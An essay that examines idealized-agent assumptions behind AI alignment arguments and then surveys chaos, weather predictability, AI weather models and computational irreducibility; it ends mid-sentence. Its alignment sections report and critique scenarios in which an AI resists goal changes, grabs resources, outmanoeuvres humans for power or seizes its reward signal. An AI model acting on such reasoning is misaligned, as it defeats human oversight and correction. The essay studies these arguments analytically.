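# Limits on Prediction and Idealized Models of Agents in AI Alignment

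## The idealized agent and the arguments built on it

An idealized agent is a model of a decision-maker who knows all the relevant facts, computes every consequence of every available action without using any time or computing power, and picks the best action. Economists and philosophers have long used such models to study rational choice. The models are also common in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Several well-known arguments about advanced AI start from what an idealized agent would do.

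No physical system can be an idealized agent. A real agent is bounded, because it has limited information, memory and time to compute. It is also embedded: it is a physical part of the world it reasons about, and other things in that world can damage it, copy it or switch it off. Some arguments about advanced AI may hold equally for a bounded, embedded agent, while others may depend on powers of prediction that nothing could have. Telling them apart requires identifying what the idealization assumes and which of those assumptions each argument relies on.

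### Choosing by expected utility

The standard formal model is the expected-utility maximizer, an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average value. For an action a, that average is

EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes o. Pₐ(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is the outcome's utility, a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers it.

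The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it keeps the walker dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not.

- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave the umbrella: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

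The walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry and free, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. Utilities therefore have to record how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

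An expected-utility maximizer can be uncertain, as the walker is about the weather, but it needs a complete list of actions and outcomes, a probability for each outcome, and time to do the calculation. This is easy with two actions and two kinds of weather. For an agent choosing among everything it might do over the next ten years, the list alone would be unmanageable. The textbook set-up also assumes that every action is available in every state of the world, but a power cut can stop a machine from acting.

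### Laplace's demon and its three idealizations

The best-known picture of perfect prediction is in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, translated 1902) by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the situation of everything in it, and could analyse all this information. For it, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". Later writers named this intelligence Laplace's demon.

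Laplace thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence, even after its successes in astronomy. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) that the demon was a straw man, and that Laplace's real point was the need for probability in the face of ignorance. Laplace's essay does turn to probability within a few pages. In one example, someone is about to draw from the third of three urns, one of which holds only black balls and the other two only white. An observer who knows nothing more should put the chance of a black ball at one third. If the observer learns that the first urn holds white balls, the chance rises to one half, and if the second turns out to hold white balls too, black is certain, although the contents of the urns have not changed.

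The demon combines three idealizations, and an agent could have any one of them without the others.

One idealization is that the agent fully knows the present state of the world and the laws by which each state leads to the next. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) treats knowledge of the state and knowledge of the laws as separate kinds of omniscience, since an agent might have the right laws but imprecise measurements, or precise measurements but slightly wrong laws.

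The demon can also work out at once what follows from the state and the laws, for any future date. Complete knowledge of the state and the laws does not by itself provide this ability. A chess program has the exact position and rules, but it still cannot work out who will win from most positions because there are too many lines of play to search.

Finally, the demon is outside the universe it predicts, so it takes up no room there and its calculations disturb nothing. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models of rational action also treat the agent as separate from its environment, as a chess player is separate from the board. An embedded agent's model of the world has to fit inside that world, and the agent has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change or fail. Extra computing power may not overcome these limits. According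 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, even an infinite intelligence could not have the computing power to predict the actual future if it were embedded in a world remotely like ours. A forecaster inside the world might also have to reveal its forecast to a device built to do the opposite, a case Ismael examines in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*.

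These difficulties do not depend on whether nature is deterministic. An agent inside a deterministic world might still be unable to find out what will happen, and some parts of a world governed by chance could be easy to predict.

### Forecasts, probabilities and rankings

Arguments about advanced AI also differ in how good the agent's predictions have to be. The most demanding requirement is an exact forecast, such as that it will rain at three o'clock. A weaker requirement is a well-calibrated probability, which means that if the agent gives a 60 percent chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 60 percent of them. Weaker still is a ranking of actions, such as the judgement that taking an umbrella is better than leaving it.

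With the first set of utilities in the umbrella example, taking the umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain is above one half. A walker who believes the chance is 90 percent when it is really 60 percent has a poor forecast but still chooses correctly. An agent can also rank options by rules of thumb, without foreseeing the final outcome. A chess player with no idea how the game will end can still prefer keeping a queen to losing it for nothing. Such rules sometimes mislead, since giving up a queen occasionally wins the game.

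Frigg and colleagues show that an agent that cannot make exact forecasts cannot always rely on probabilities instead. In their story the demon has two apprentices, who forecast the number of fish in a pond. Both can compute anything, but neither can measure the starting population exactly, so each follows 1,024 possible starting values forward in time. The senior apprentice knows the true law of population growth, and her probabilities stay informative. The freshman uses a law that is off by at most 0.005 in a single week's step, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two sets of probabilities still agree fairly well after four weeks, but after eight they hardly overlap, and the freshman is confident of things that do not happen.

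The pond is an invented case, and its equation is a standard example of chaotic behaviour. The case proves that a nearly correct model can give badly wrong probabilities, but not how often this happens in practice. Frigg and colleagues argue that the problem is general among nonlinear models, in which effects are not simply proportional to causes. If they are right, an argument that requires only calibrated probabilities still assumes a lot about the agent, while one that requires only a ranking may assume much less.

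### The paperclip maximizer

The most famous idealized agent in the alignment literature has a deliberately silly goal, which is to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that this could be the sole goal of a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, because such an intellect need not share any human goals. In his thought experiment, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system. The machine starts turning first the Earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it does everything it can to resist attempts to change its goal.

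In the formula, U(o) is the number of paperclips in outcome o. An action that adds one paperclip on average scores higher than one that adds none, whatever else it destroys, because nothing else has value in U. The machine could harm people without being hostile to them, because it has a use for the materials they depend on and one more paperclip always increases U.

The outcome also depends on what the machine is able to do. A machine with the same goal and poor foresight might fill a warehouse and then run out of wire. Bostrom attributes the danger to a superintelligence's "superior planning ability" and to the technologies it could develop. In one passage, a superintelligence would outperform humans at understanding which policies lead to which results. In another, it would be able "to bring about almost any possible outcome", which is close to omnipotence. The paper does not make clear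 which of these abilities the story depends on, though Bostrom did describe the whole paper as a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas.

### Why theorists begin with unbounded agents

Some alignment theorists start by assuming unlimited computing power, though they know no real machine has it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its mathematical work on alignment, explains why in *unbounded analysis*. The term means working out how a program would behave when running it would take a physically impossible amount of computing power.

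Yudkowsky's main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because chess moves don't follow necessarily from one another as steps in arithmetic do. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal line of play to its end. The search would have taken far too long to run, and the computer Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 47 years later. Still, Shannon understood better than Poe what kind of work a chess program has to do. He also proposed a practical shortcut: search only part of the way, then judge the position by counting pieces. This shortcut makes most sense as an approximation to the full search.

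In *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI (2015) asked the same kind of question about alignment, namely what would remain unsolved even if the problem were far simpler. Its example was a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. The computer's program would have to model the world, predict the results of different plans, and rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contained. MIRI reported that nobody knew how to write such a program, even if speed didn't matter. Theorists did have a brute-force method for a different task, maximizing a score that the environment sends back. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. But that method treats each hypothesis about the world as a black box, so it offers no way to identify the diamond in a predicted future.

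A fully specified model also makes disagreements easier to settle. Yudkowsky writes that because AIXI had an exact definition, nobody could reply "I didn't mean that" when critics pointed out that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal. The case for putting theory first also rests partly on the stakes. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) accept that engineers often get things working before anyone can explain them, but argue that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes could kill people.

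The worry about this method is that its conclusions may come from the idealization itself. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) observe that people often assume implicitly that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. They connect this assumption to Laplace's demon. If the world is as predictable as the demon suggests, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to exploit that regularity in any domain. They answer that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent cannot predict some systems, so greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in dealing with them.

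Yudkowsky warns of a related mistake, which is to make an assumption that removes the problem being studied. For example, theorists might ask how an agent could justifiably trust a successor that it is about to build. If they assume that the agent can simulate the successor exactly, the problem disappears. But an agent that can do this must be larger than its successor, so the assumption excludes the interesting case, in which the successor is not weaker than its maker.

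An unbounded model can be used to show that nobody knows how to solve a problem, or to forecast what a real machine will do. Assuming unlimited computing power strengthens the first kind of argument, because the problem remains unsolved even with that advantage. A forecast needs the further premise that machines behave more like the ideal as they become more capable. Yudkowsky gives some reason to think so. Early chess programs had odd habits that came from their particular algorithms, while modern ones seem to human onlookers simply to make good moves. He says only that this may sometimes happen, though, and chess could be a favourable case. Unlimited computing power would let a program sort a list by trying every possible order until one was right, but practical sorting programs work nothing like that.

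In defence of theory, MIRI describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One of the resulting designs used tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. MIRI concludes that tests on a simplified virtual board would have missed this possibility. A simplified model of an agent could miss something just as important, such as the time and computation that thinking takes or the agent's uncertainty about itself.

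### Four arguments about advanced AI

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will find some of the same means useful, such as survival and resources. Soares and Fallenstein argue that more resources help with nearly any goal, so a superintelligent agent would by default have incentives to take resources that humanity is using and to resist attempts to change its behaviour. The argument seems to assume that computation is free, since the agent has to work out that these means serve its goal, though it may only have to rank its options.

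A second argument is that an AI far better than people at seeing where plans lead could outmanoeuvre them over years and gain power they could not take back. This appears to assume that the AI has both full knowledge of the present state, including what people know and intend, and unlimited computation for working through long chains of events.

The argument about maximizing behaviour starts from mathematical results called representation theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers conclude from these theorems that certain rational constraints on preference entail that all rational agents maximize expected utility. Some people then infer that a sufficiently rational AI would push its goal to extremes, as the paperclip maximizer does. This argument also appears to assume unlimited computation, because an agent can hardly keep its preferences consistent across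 every possible gamble without working out what each gamble involves.

Bostrom's argument for goal preservation is that an agent whose top goal is X will not rationally switch to Y if it expects the switch to make X less likely. He restricts the argument to machines with a definite, clearly identified top goal, and adds that humans might not have one. To apply the argument, an agent must compare what it would do with its present goal and what it would do with a different one, which looks like predicting its own future conduct as though from outside the world.

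## Chaos and the growth of small errors

Laplace's demon knows the present state of the world exactly, but a physical agent has to measure it, and every measurement leaves some error. Often the error stays small. If an astronomer's estimate of a planet's position is slightly off today, the prediction for next year will be only a little worse. In a chaotic system, however, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, and the forecast soon becomes no better than a guess.

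### How much time precision buys

Suppose that two copies of a chaotic system start a small distance δ₀ apart. While they remain close, the distance between them grows on average as

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences grow. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of size Δ has a useful forecast until δ(t) reaches Δ. Solving for the time gives

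t = (1/λ) ln(Δ / δ₀)

If Δ is the typical error of a simple baseline, such as the historical average, then t is the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast still beats that baseline.

Because of the logarithm, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the prediction by 2.3/λ, however precise the measurement already was. If errors double every day, a tenfold improvement adds 3.3 days. Adding a hundred days would require a starting error about 10³⁰ times smaller.

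Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. They suspect this is why weather forecasts have improved at a steady pace while the computing power used for them has grown exponentially. They also point out that some error will always remain, because instruments give a finite number of digits, and heat and quantum effects add noise.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) analyzes an idealized version of pinball. Three round disks form a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them. The ball moves at constant speed and leaves each disk at the same angle it arrived, so calculating its path takes only simple geometry.

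The errors grow because the disks are curved. Suppose the ball is travelling along a line that passes a distance b from the centre of a disk of radius R. It hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A second ball on a parallel path, shifted sideways by a tiny distance db, hits at an angle that differs by dθ = db / (R cos θ). After the bounce, the two directions differ by 2dθ. The balls then travel at least a distance L to the next disk, by which time they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1,

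new error ≥ (2L / R) × old error

With disks of radius 2 cm placed 5 cm apart, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, reaches about 0.5 cm after 11 bounces and 2.4 cm after 12. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of the next disk misses it.

A player who knew the ball's position to within 10⁻⁷ metres would lose track of it after eight bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would add about four bounces, because the error grows fivefold with each bounce and ln 1000 / ln 5 is 4.3.

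Heninger treats the size of an atom as the smallest possible error, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. This limit may be too strict, since the principle alone allows a much more precise measurement of the centre of something as heavy as a pinball. But even an error a million times smaller would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces. Professional players do better by keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board.

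### Lorenz's argument for a fixed limit

In the pinball formula, more precision always lets you predict more bounces, even if only a few more. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that for the weather there might be a date beyond which nobody could forecast, however small the starting error.

*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) contrasts this argument with Lorenz's better-known model of 1963. That model has only three equations, and a forecaster could predict it as far ahead as desired by making the starting error small enough. The real atmosphere has motions of many sizes, from storm systems to the clouds within them and the small eddies within the clouds. Errors grow faster in the smaller motions. Lorenz estimated that errors in the position and strength of a storm system double about every three days, while errors in a single cloud double much sooner.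 Errors in the eddies spoil the forecast of the clouds, which eventually spoils the forecast of the storm. Because λ is larger for smaller errors, the simple formula no longer holds.

Palmer illustrates the result with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts storms well for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes confines the errors to smaller motions. If errors grow twice as fast there, the improvement adds only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter, and so on:

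7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the original range.

Whether such a series has a finite sum depends on how the atmosphere's energy is divided among motions of different sizes. Lecture slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2017) give the reasoning. Suppose kinetic energy falls off as k⁻ᵖ, where k is the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller motions. The time an error takes to spread to motions twice as large is then proportional to k^(−(3−p)/2). If p is less than 3, these steps get shorter as the motions get smaller, and their sum is finite. For p = 5/3, the value in Lorenz's turbulent flows, each step takes about 0.63 times as long as the next larger one. If p is 3 or more, the steps do not get shorter, and greater precision can extend the forecast without limit.

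In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues cite growing evidence that the atmosphere's medium-sized motions resemble the 5/3 case, but add that it remains unclear how well the turbulence models represent real weather. Researchers also disagree about the smallest motions. In *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) argue that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules damps out such a tiny disturbance. Palmer replied that their model was plausible but heuristic, and that nobody had rigorously proved or disproved the effect.

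Palmer had linked the question to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. An AI system has since solved that problem. The proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that a smooth solution to the equations can break down in finite time. This does not settle Lorenz's question, because a breakdown in one flow does not show how fast small errors grow in ordinary weather.

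### Estimates of the limit for weather

Experiments with physics-based computer models mostly put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at two to three weeks. Zhang and colleagues ran groups of ten forecasts from slightly different starting states. In one set, the differences were as large as the real uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, and in another they were a tenth as large. They concluded that useful forecasts reached about ten days, up from seven days 30 years earlier, and that the tenfold improvement would extend them by up to five days. If errors grow exponentially at a constant rate, that gain means they double about every day and a half. The researchers found much less room to improve thunderstorm forecasts.

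One case was a cold surge that hit northern Europe in January 2016. The main forecast, made 15 days ahead, missed it, and so did a second forecast from an almost identical starting state. The two forecasts differed from each other about as much as the main forecast differed from the real weather.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig reduced the starting error in steps to a thousandth of its present size. At first the forecast horizon grew as the simple formula predicts. Once the starting error was below about a tenth of today's, the error grew faster and each further reduction extended the horizon less. The horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days, much as Lorenz's argument suggests. The exact figure depends on how much error they chose to tolerate, and these runs were too coarse to represent individual storm clouds.

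*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites other simulations in which errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts can extend some forecasting skill to about 23 days.

### AI forecasts within the limit

Physics-based models calculate the weather from the laws of motion, heat and moisture. Most AI models instead learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. A neural network takes in the state of the whole atmosphere and produces the state about 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, the model uses each output as its next input.

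*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that neural network weather models have beaten the best physics-based ones on standard measures for up to ten days ahead, while running 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Few people expected this. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier estimate that forecasting from data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a method that looks for close matches in past weather, whereas neural networks learn general patterns.

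Hurricane forecasts have improved too. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reported that a Google DeepMind model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 percent five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

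These gains continue a long trend. Zhang and colleagues note that the center's five-day forecasts of Atlantic storm paths in 2016 were more accurate than its two-day forecasts in 1990. All of these forecasts look ahead much less than two weeks, a range in which better methods can still improve accuracy.

### Thirty days with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked how far ahead an AI model could forecast from the best possible starting state. They used GraphCast, another Google DeepMind model, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They knew what weather had followed each one, so they gradually adjusted the starting state until the forecast matched that weather. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

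Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had 86 percent less error on average, and at least 77 percent less in every case. For 61 of the starting times, the forecasts were fitted to 32 days of later weather. These forecasts were useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and still had some detectable skill at 33.

This method cannot forecast next month's weather, because it requires already knowing that weather. But Vonich and Hakim argued that the atmosphere must be at least this predictable on large scales, and that the fast growth of small errors may only weakly affect large weather systems.

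An adjusted starting state can also compensate for faults in GraphCast itself. The adjusted states reduced GraphCast's error four days ahead by 62 percent, but the same states reduced the error of Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design, by only 21 percent.

A follow-up study, Vonich and Hakim's *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), made the 30-day result harder to interpret. Vonich and Hakim kept the same starting states and adjusted GraphCast instead. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, a quarter of one percent of the model's size, also cut the ten-day error by 86 percent. Changing the model could therefore reduce the error as much as changing the starting state, so one could not tell from the better forecasts which of the two had been wrong.

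Allowing a separate correction for each day of the forecast improved the match further, but it also made overfitting more likely, where the corrections fit one stretch of weather without capturing anything general. Vonich and Hakim wrote that this made them less certain that their 30-day result was evidence of a longer limit. For now, the result shows that GraphCast can reproduce a month of known weather after careful tuning, but it is much weaker evidence that better measurements would make it possible to forecast a month ahead.

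### Why AI models miss the butterfly effect

AI weather models also do not handle very small errors as physics-based models do. Selz and Craig gave six AI models starting states that differed by only a thousandth of today's uncertainty. In some models, these differences grew no faster than large ones do. Taken at face value, that would mean that precise enough data could extend a forecast indefinitely. In others, numerical noise made the differences grow quickly at first. For two models, the noise disappeared when the researchers ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

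Chen and colleagues tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. The spread of these forecasts grew realistically on large scales. But in the one model that began with unusually small differences at fine scales, those differences did not grow as expected. Both studies used a single starting date, in June 2021.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing effect to coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few summary quantities instead of all its details. Weather records leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so AI models aren't trained on them. To test this, the researchers trained 12 networks of the same design on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of small errors. Those trained on only the slow variables, at longer intervals, did not,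 but their forecasts of those variables were about seven times more accurate.

They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps showed something more like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were skilful for only two days. Their explanation is that a model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small motions on large ones without picking up the fast-growing errors of the small motions. A bounded forecaster can therefore sometimes forecast further ahead by ignoring detail.

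The lack of a butterfly effect in an AI model is therefore poor evidence that the atmosphere lacks one. Vonich and Hakim may still be right that large-scale errors matter most in practice. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggested that large-scale errors may often limit forecasts of medium-sized weather systems, and Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing effect harms today's forecasts. Errors in today's starting conditions are large enough to swamp the effect of anything as small as a butterfly.

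### Errors in the model

A forecaster may also have the laws slightly wrong. Suppose the starting state is perfect, but the model adds a small error ε at every step, and existing errors grow by a factor g per step. After n steps the total error is about

ε × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

In the pinball game, where g is 5, an atom-sized mistake in modelling each bounce leads to a 3 cm error in the predicted position after 13 bounces. An imperfect model therefore makes the forecast fail almost as quickly as an imperfect measurement does.

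Forecasters can partly address uncertainty about the starting state by running many forecasts from slightly different states and reporting how often each outcome occurs. This can fail when every forecast uses the same slightly wrong law, as in Frigg and colleagues' fish pond example. Philosophers call this sensitivity to small errors in a model the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect.

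Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, question how often small errors in a model's equations lead to large errors in its forecasts. Those who think this is common had cited theorems about structural stability. A model lacks structural stability if arbitrarily small changes to its equations can alter the overall pattern of its behaviour. The theorems do not show that the problem is common, because a model can lack structural stability even if most small changes barely affect its forecasts for a long time.

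Weather forecasters can check for the hawkmoth effect because they issue probabilities every day and soon learn how often they were right. They also allow for some of their models' faults by adding random variation to processes too small to represent directly, a practice that Palmer dates to 1999. The effect is a more serious worry for forecasts of situations that have never arisen, because there is no record against which to check the probabilities.

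### What stays predictable

Some properties of a chaotic system remain predictable. After 12 bounces, nobody can predict the direction of Heninger's pinball, but its speed is unchanged because the collisions lose no energy. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, generalizes this in *Chaos Induces Abstractions* (2021). In a chaotic system, details too small to measure soon determine where everything is, so what an observer knew about the starting positions becomes useless. The observer can still use conserved quantities such as total energy, which can be enough for a simple description on a larger scale. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules whose paths nobody could follow, yet their number, their energy and the volume of the container are enough to predict the pressure.

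Long-run averages and distributions can survive too. The standard equation behind the fish pond is

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Here x is the population on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors double at each step on average, so a starting error of one part in ten billion ruins the forecast after about 33 steps. But from almost any starting value, x averages ½ over the long run and spends one third of its time below ¼. Similarly, a forecaster can say how much rain usually falls in July without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day next July.

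This does not work for every chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time, while others can settle into several kinds of behaviour depending on how they start. A few patterns may still hold in these cases, such as how a fluid's energy is divided among motions of different sizes.

Weather services estimate the odds of particular events for the days before a forecast loses all its skill. They typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and the spread among them shows how far to trust the result each time. According to Palmer, disaster-relief agencies used to wait until a disaster had happened before sending help. Now they weigh costs and benefits in advance to choose a threshold probability, and if the forecast probability exceeds it, they send food, medicine and shelter before the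 storm arrives.

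## Processes with no computational shortcut

Even with perfect measurements, a real agent would have to compute what follows from them, which Laplace's demon does without effort. For some processes, it may be impossible to find the outcome with much less work than running the process itself. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, named this property computational irreducibility.

### A planet and a row of cells

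A planet on a circular orbit, with no other planets to disturb it, is easy to predict. If each orbit takes T days, then after t days the planet has turned through

angle = 360° × t / T

Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* that traditional theoretical science relies on computational shortcuts, such as the formula for an idealized planet's orbit. The formula gives the planet's angle at any time without calculating its motion in between, so working out the angle a million years ahead takes barely more effort than working it out for next week.

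His favourite example of a process that seems to have no shortcut is Rule 30, which he describes in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019). It is a cellular automaton, meaning a set of cells that all change together, step by step, according to the same rule. In Rule 30 the cells form a single row, and each is black or white. At every step:

- If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left neighbour.
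- Otherwise, the cell takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour.

Here are the first five rows, starting from one black cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white:

```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

Some regular stripes form on the left of the pattern, but the column down the centre looks random. It doesn't settle into a repeating cycle in the first billion steps. The obvious way to find the centre cell's colour at step n is to run the rule for n steps, which takes about n² cell updates.

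This difficulty is separate from chaos. The fish-pond equation is chaotic, but it has an exact formula, xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀). An agent that knew x₀ to enough digits could use the formula to jump straight to any week. Rule 30's starting state is a single black cell and its rule fits in two sentences, so the agent has nothing to measure, and the only obstacle to prediction is the amount of computation required.

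Wolfram calls a process irreducible if every method of predicting it takes nearly as much computation as the process itself. One can always write some formula for the outcome, but he counts it as a shortcut only if it is simple and easy to evaluate. He also claims that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple will tend to be irreducible. This claim rests on a general principle that he proposed after studying many simple programs but has not proved.

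### What mathematicians have proved

When Wolfram announced his prizes, nobody had proved that even Rule 30 lacks a shortcut. One of the three prize questions is whether finding the nth cell of the centre column always takes work at least proportional to n.

A process can look complicated and still have a computational shortcut. Wolfram describes another automaton whose centre column is the Thue–Morse sequence, which never becomes periodic. The nth term is 1 if n written in binary has an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. One million in binary has seven 1s, so the millionth term is 1, and we can find it without computing the earlier terms.

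Mathematicians have also been wrong about where shortcuts exist. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute the nth digit of π without computing all the earlier ones, which mathematicians had assumed was impossible. The work still grows at least in proportion to n.

More is known about a related automaton, Rule 110. Under this rule, a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1 (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). Cook had earlier proved that Rule 110 can imitate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. The starting row encodes the machine and its data, and the changing pattern carries out the computation.

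Some questions about such a system are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. Because Rule 110 can run any program, some questions about whether it will ever produce a certain pattern are undecidable too.

The physicist Cristopher Moore extended this to moving objects in 1990, showing that a single particle in three dimensions, under suitably designed forces, can simulate a Turing machine. Even someone who knew the particle's exact starting position could have no general method for answering most questions about its long-run behaviour. But Moore's construction stores the machine's memory in the infinitely many digits of the particle's position, and no real particle has a position that exact. Undecidability also concerns what happens over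 unlimited time. Running Rule 110 for a thousand steps gives its state after a thousand steps, and a plan with a deadline depends only on answers of this kind.

For a bounded agent, how quickly it can find the answer matters more. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NC is the class of problems within P that many processors working at once can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. For a process of a million steps, the square of the base-2 logarithm is about 400, so a parallel method of this kind might need a few hundred rounds of work instead of the million steps of direct simulation.

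Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in P. Researchers had previously thought that Rule 110 needed exponentially many steps to imitate a Turing machine, in which case a fast way to predict it would have been little use for predicting ordinary programs. Neary and Woods showed that polynomially many steps are enough. According to their survey, *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), a very fast parallel method for predicting Rule 110, meaning one in NC, would therefore imply that P = NC, which is widely believed to be false. No one has proved that P and NC differ, so such a method has not been ruled out.

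The result also does not rule out smaller shortcuts. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* examines models of fluids in which particles move along a grid and collide. Direct simulation on a parallel computer takes time proportional to the number of steps, t. The paper shows that, under another unproved assumption, no parallel method can take fundamentally less time than √t. For a million steps, this limit would still allow a method that took about a thousand.

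*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine-learning paper, therefore goes too far when it infers from results like these that finding a cell's state in Rule 110 requires simulating every step in order. P-completeness also describes the difficulty of the hardest cases. Neary and Woods's proof uses specially arranged starting rows, and other rows may be easier to predict.

### Physical limits on computing

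An agent could try to overcome a lack of shortcuts with faster computers, but physics limits how fast they can be. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k T ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer that uses 100 watts can erase at most about 3 × 10²² bits per second. This limit has a way around it. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that the cost applies only to operations that lose information, and that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to do any computation with reversible operations, which lose none.

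Lloyd derives a more basic limit from quantum mechanics. A computer with energy E can perform at most

2E / πħ

operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, by Einstein's formula E = mc², which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Its memory could hold about 10³¹ bits. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise the total speed, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly. Lloyd doubts that engineers could reach some of these extremes. Almost all the energy in a real computer is locked up in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing.

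A one-kilogram computer at Lloyd's limit could run Rule 30 for about 10²⁵ steps in one second, because the work of computing n steps grows only as n². Irreducibility therefore still allows an agent to learn an outcome early, but only if the agent can run the steps faster than the process does.

Exponential growth is a much bigger problem. An agent that examines every combination of n yes-or-no decisions has 2ⁿ cases to check. Suppose it needs only one operation for each case:

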